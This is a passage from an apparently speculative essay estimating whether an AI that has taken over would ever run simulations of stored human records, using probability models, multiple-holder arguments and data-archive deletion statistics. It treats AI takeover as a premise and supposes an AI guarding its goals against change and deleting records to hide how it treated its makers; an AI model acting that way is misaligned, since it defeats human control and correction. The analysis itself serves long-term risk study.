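The logs also cover very little time. NCAR's scientists often return to data two to five years after storing it, so even three years of logs miss some of this later use. An AI might keep its records for billions of years, and no human archive can show what happens over that much time.

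### Does enough time make a run certain?

Over billions of years, something might prompt the AI to run a record even if the chance in any one year is tiny. Suppose the chance is one in a billion every year. Then the chance of at least one run within ten billion years is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^(10¹⁰) ≈ 1 − e⁻¹⁰ = 99.995%.

This result depends on the yearly chance staying the same. Suppose instead that it starts at one in a million, a thousand times higher, and then falls as the AI runs out of reasons. If the chance in year *t* is

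10⁻⁶ / (1 + *t*/10,000)²,

then adding it up over all future years gives 10⁻⁶ × 10,000 = 0.01. The chance that the AI ever runs anyone is 1 − e^(−0.01), or just under 1%, even if it keeps the records forever.

If the chance falls more slowly, the result is in between. The middle column of the table uses 10⁻⁶ / (1 + *t*/10,000), without the square.

| Years since the takeover | Constant, one in a billion | Falling with time | Falling with the square of time |
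|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.001% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| 1 million | 0.1% | 4.5% | 1.0% |
| 1 billion | 63% | 11% | 1.0% |
| 10 billion | 99.995% | 13% | 1.0% |

In the middle column, a run eventually becomes certain, but the chance takes about 10⁴⁷ years to reach 63%. Long periods therefore make a run likely only if the yearly chance falls very slowly or not at all.

Anyone unsure which pattern is right can average the two, weighting each by its probability. Giving 10% to the constant chance and 90% to the one that falls with the square of time makes the total about 11% over ten billion years, nearly all of it from the constant case. The starting values matter little compared with these weights, unless the constant chance is much smaller than one in a billion per year. At one in a trillion per year, the constant case would give only 1% over ten billion years, even before weighting.

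A constant chance also implies that each year's outcome is independent of the last, which wouldn't be true of an AI's decisions. If it decides not to simulate anyone because proving theorems is a better use of its computers, it will make the same decision next year unless it learns something or its circumstances or goals change.

For most motives, the chance that the AI will run the stored humans falls with time. An AI that is curious about humans, or wants to know how its own values arose, will ask its best questions first and have fewer left later. If it cares slightly about people and sets aside a share of its resources for them, it will probably run them as soon as computing is plentiful. If it expects rewards from distant agents, it would most likely commit to running them early, while it still suspects that it is in a test. In all these cases, an AI that has run nobody after a million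 years probably never will.

Aliens are different because the AI may not meet any for hundreds of millions of years. Until it can observe them, it has a reason to predict them, but it could do that by simulating humans who aren't in the records. The chance that it has sold the records stays close to zero until first contact, then jumps each time it meets another civilisation. The total chance therefore depends on how many neighbours want humans, and hardly at all on how long the AI waits.

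The best reason to expect a constant yearly chance that the AI runs the records is that its goals could change. Over a billion years it might rebuild itself many times, and any rebuild could introduce an error or a new taste, such as a wish to see old things working. But an AI has a strong reason to prevent such changes, since a successor with other goals would do less of what it wants now. It can store its goals in several places and compare the copies. A constant chance of one in a billion per year therefore seems plausible for an AI that is careless about preserving its goals, but too high for a careful one.

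### One holder or many

A single AI could decide never to run anyone, but if many AIs have copies of the records, all of them have to make that choice. Suppose each has a 1% chance of ever running somebody, and the chances are independent. With 100 holders, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 1,000 holders, it is more than 99.99%. Many independent holders can therefore make a run nearly certain, even if each one's interest in humans fades quickly.

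*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* applies the same logic to industry. If several AIs have power and some want to expand quickly, they will do so unless the AIs coordinate or the others fight them. Simulations of stored humans would be harder to prevent than factories, because an AI could run them on a small computer that nobody else can see.

The records could end up with many holders. Rival AIs might each scan people during the takeover or steal one another's files, or a buyer might resell its copy. A single AI could also split up as it expands. If it spreads over millions of galaxies, its parts will be too far apart to consult each other, and each may carry its own backup of Earth.

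But those parts would probably not be independent. If they all start with the same goals and the same information, they will make the same decision, so the chance that any of them runs people is about the same for a million parts as for one. The 1% would then mostly be the chance that their shared goals include a reason to run people. The number of holders matters much more for AIs with different makers, or for parts that have become different over a long time. In AI 2027, Consensus-1 would be the only holder.

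### Losing the records

The records also have to survive until somebody wants them. Suppose the AI runs someone with a constant yearly chance λ and loses all the records with a constant yearly chance δ. The chance that a run comes before the loss is

λ / (λ + δ).

If the chance of a run in any given period (λ) is one in a billion and the chance of losing the records in that period (δ) is one in a hundred million, a run happens before the records are lost only 9% of the time. If δ is one in a million, that falls to 0.1%. Even a constant chance of a run doesn't make one certain if the records are more likely to disappear.

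Accidental loss is the easier kind to prevent. Suppose the AI keeps three copies at separate sites, each with a one in a thousand chance of being destroyed in any century, and replaces missing copies at the end of every century. The chance of losing all three in the same century is one in a billion, so δ is one in a hundred billion per year, and the AI would run a simulation before losing the records 99% of the time. This also depends on the copies failing independently. ECMWF writes its second copies to a different type of tape so that a fault in one technology can't destroy both.

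Keeping the records in storage works only if someone maintains the copies, and an AI that has forgotten about humans might not bother. Hard drives last only about five years, and neglect would destroy records on drives or tape within decades. Records on glass would last much longer, but neglect can also make records useless without damaging them. In Microsoft's glass system, an operator deletes a file by destroying its encryption key and removing the pointers to it, while the marks stay in the glass. The AI could likewise make all 8.2 × 10²⁴ bytes unreadable by losing a key that fits on one line of text.

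Extra copies don't protect against a deliberate decision to delete. NCAR's logs record about 11 million deletions in three years. Users there paid for the space their files used and had to decide what to keep when a retention period ran out, often after 360 days. Deletions peaked within a year of a file's creation, and about 80% of the files created in the first year of the logs still existed at the end of the third. Defaults also matter. ECMWF stores files indefinitely unless users put them in a temporary area, where the system erases everything after 90 days.

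If an AI deleted its records of humans to save space, it would probably do so in the first decades after the takeover, while storage was scarce. Once it had spread to other stars, deleting them would free up almost no space in comparison, so it would need another reason, such as keeping the records from a rival or hiding how it treated its makers.
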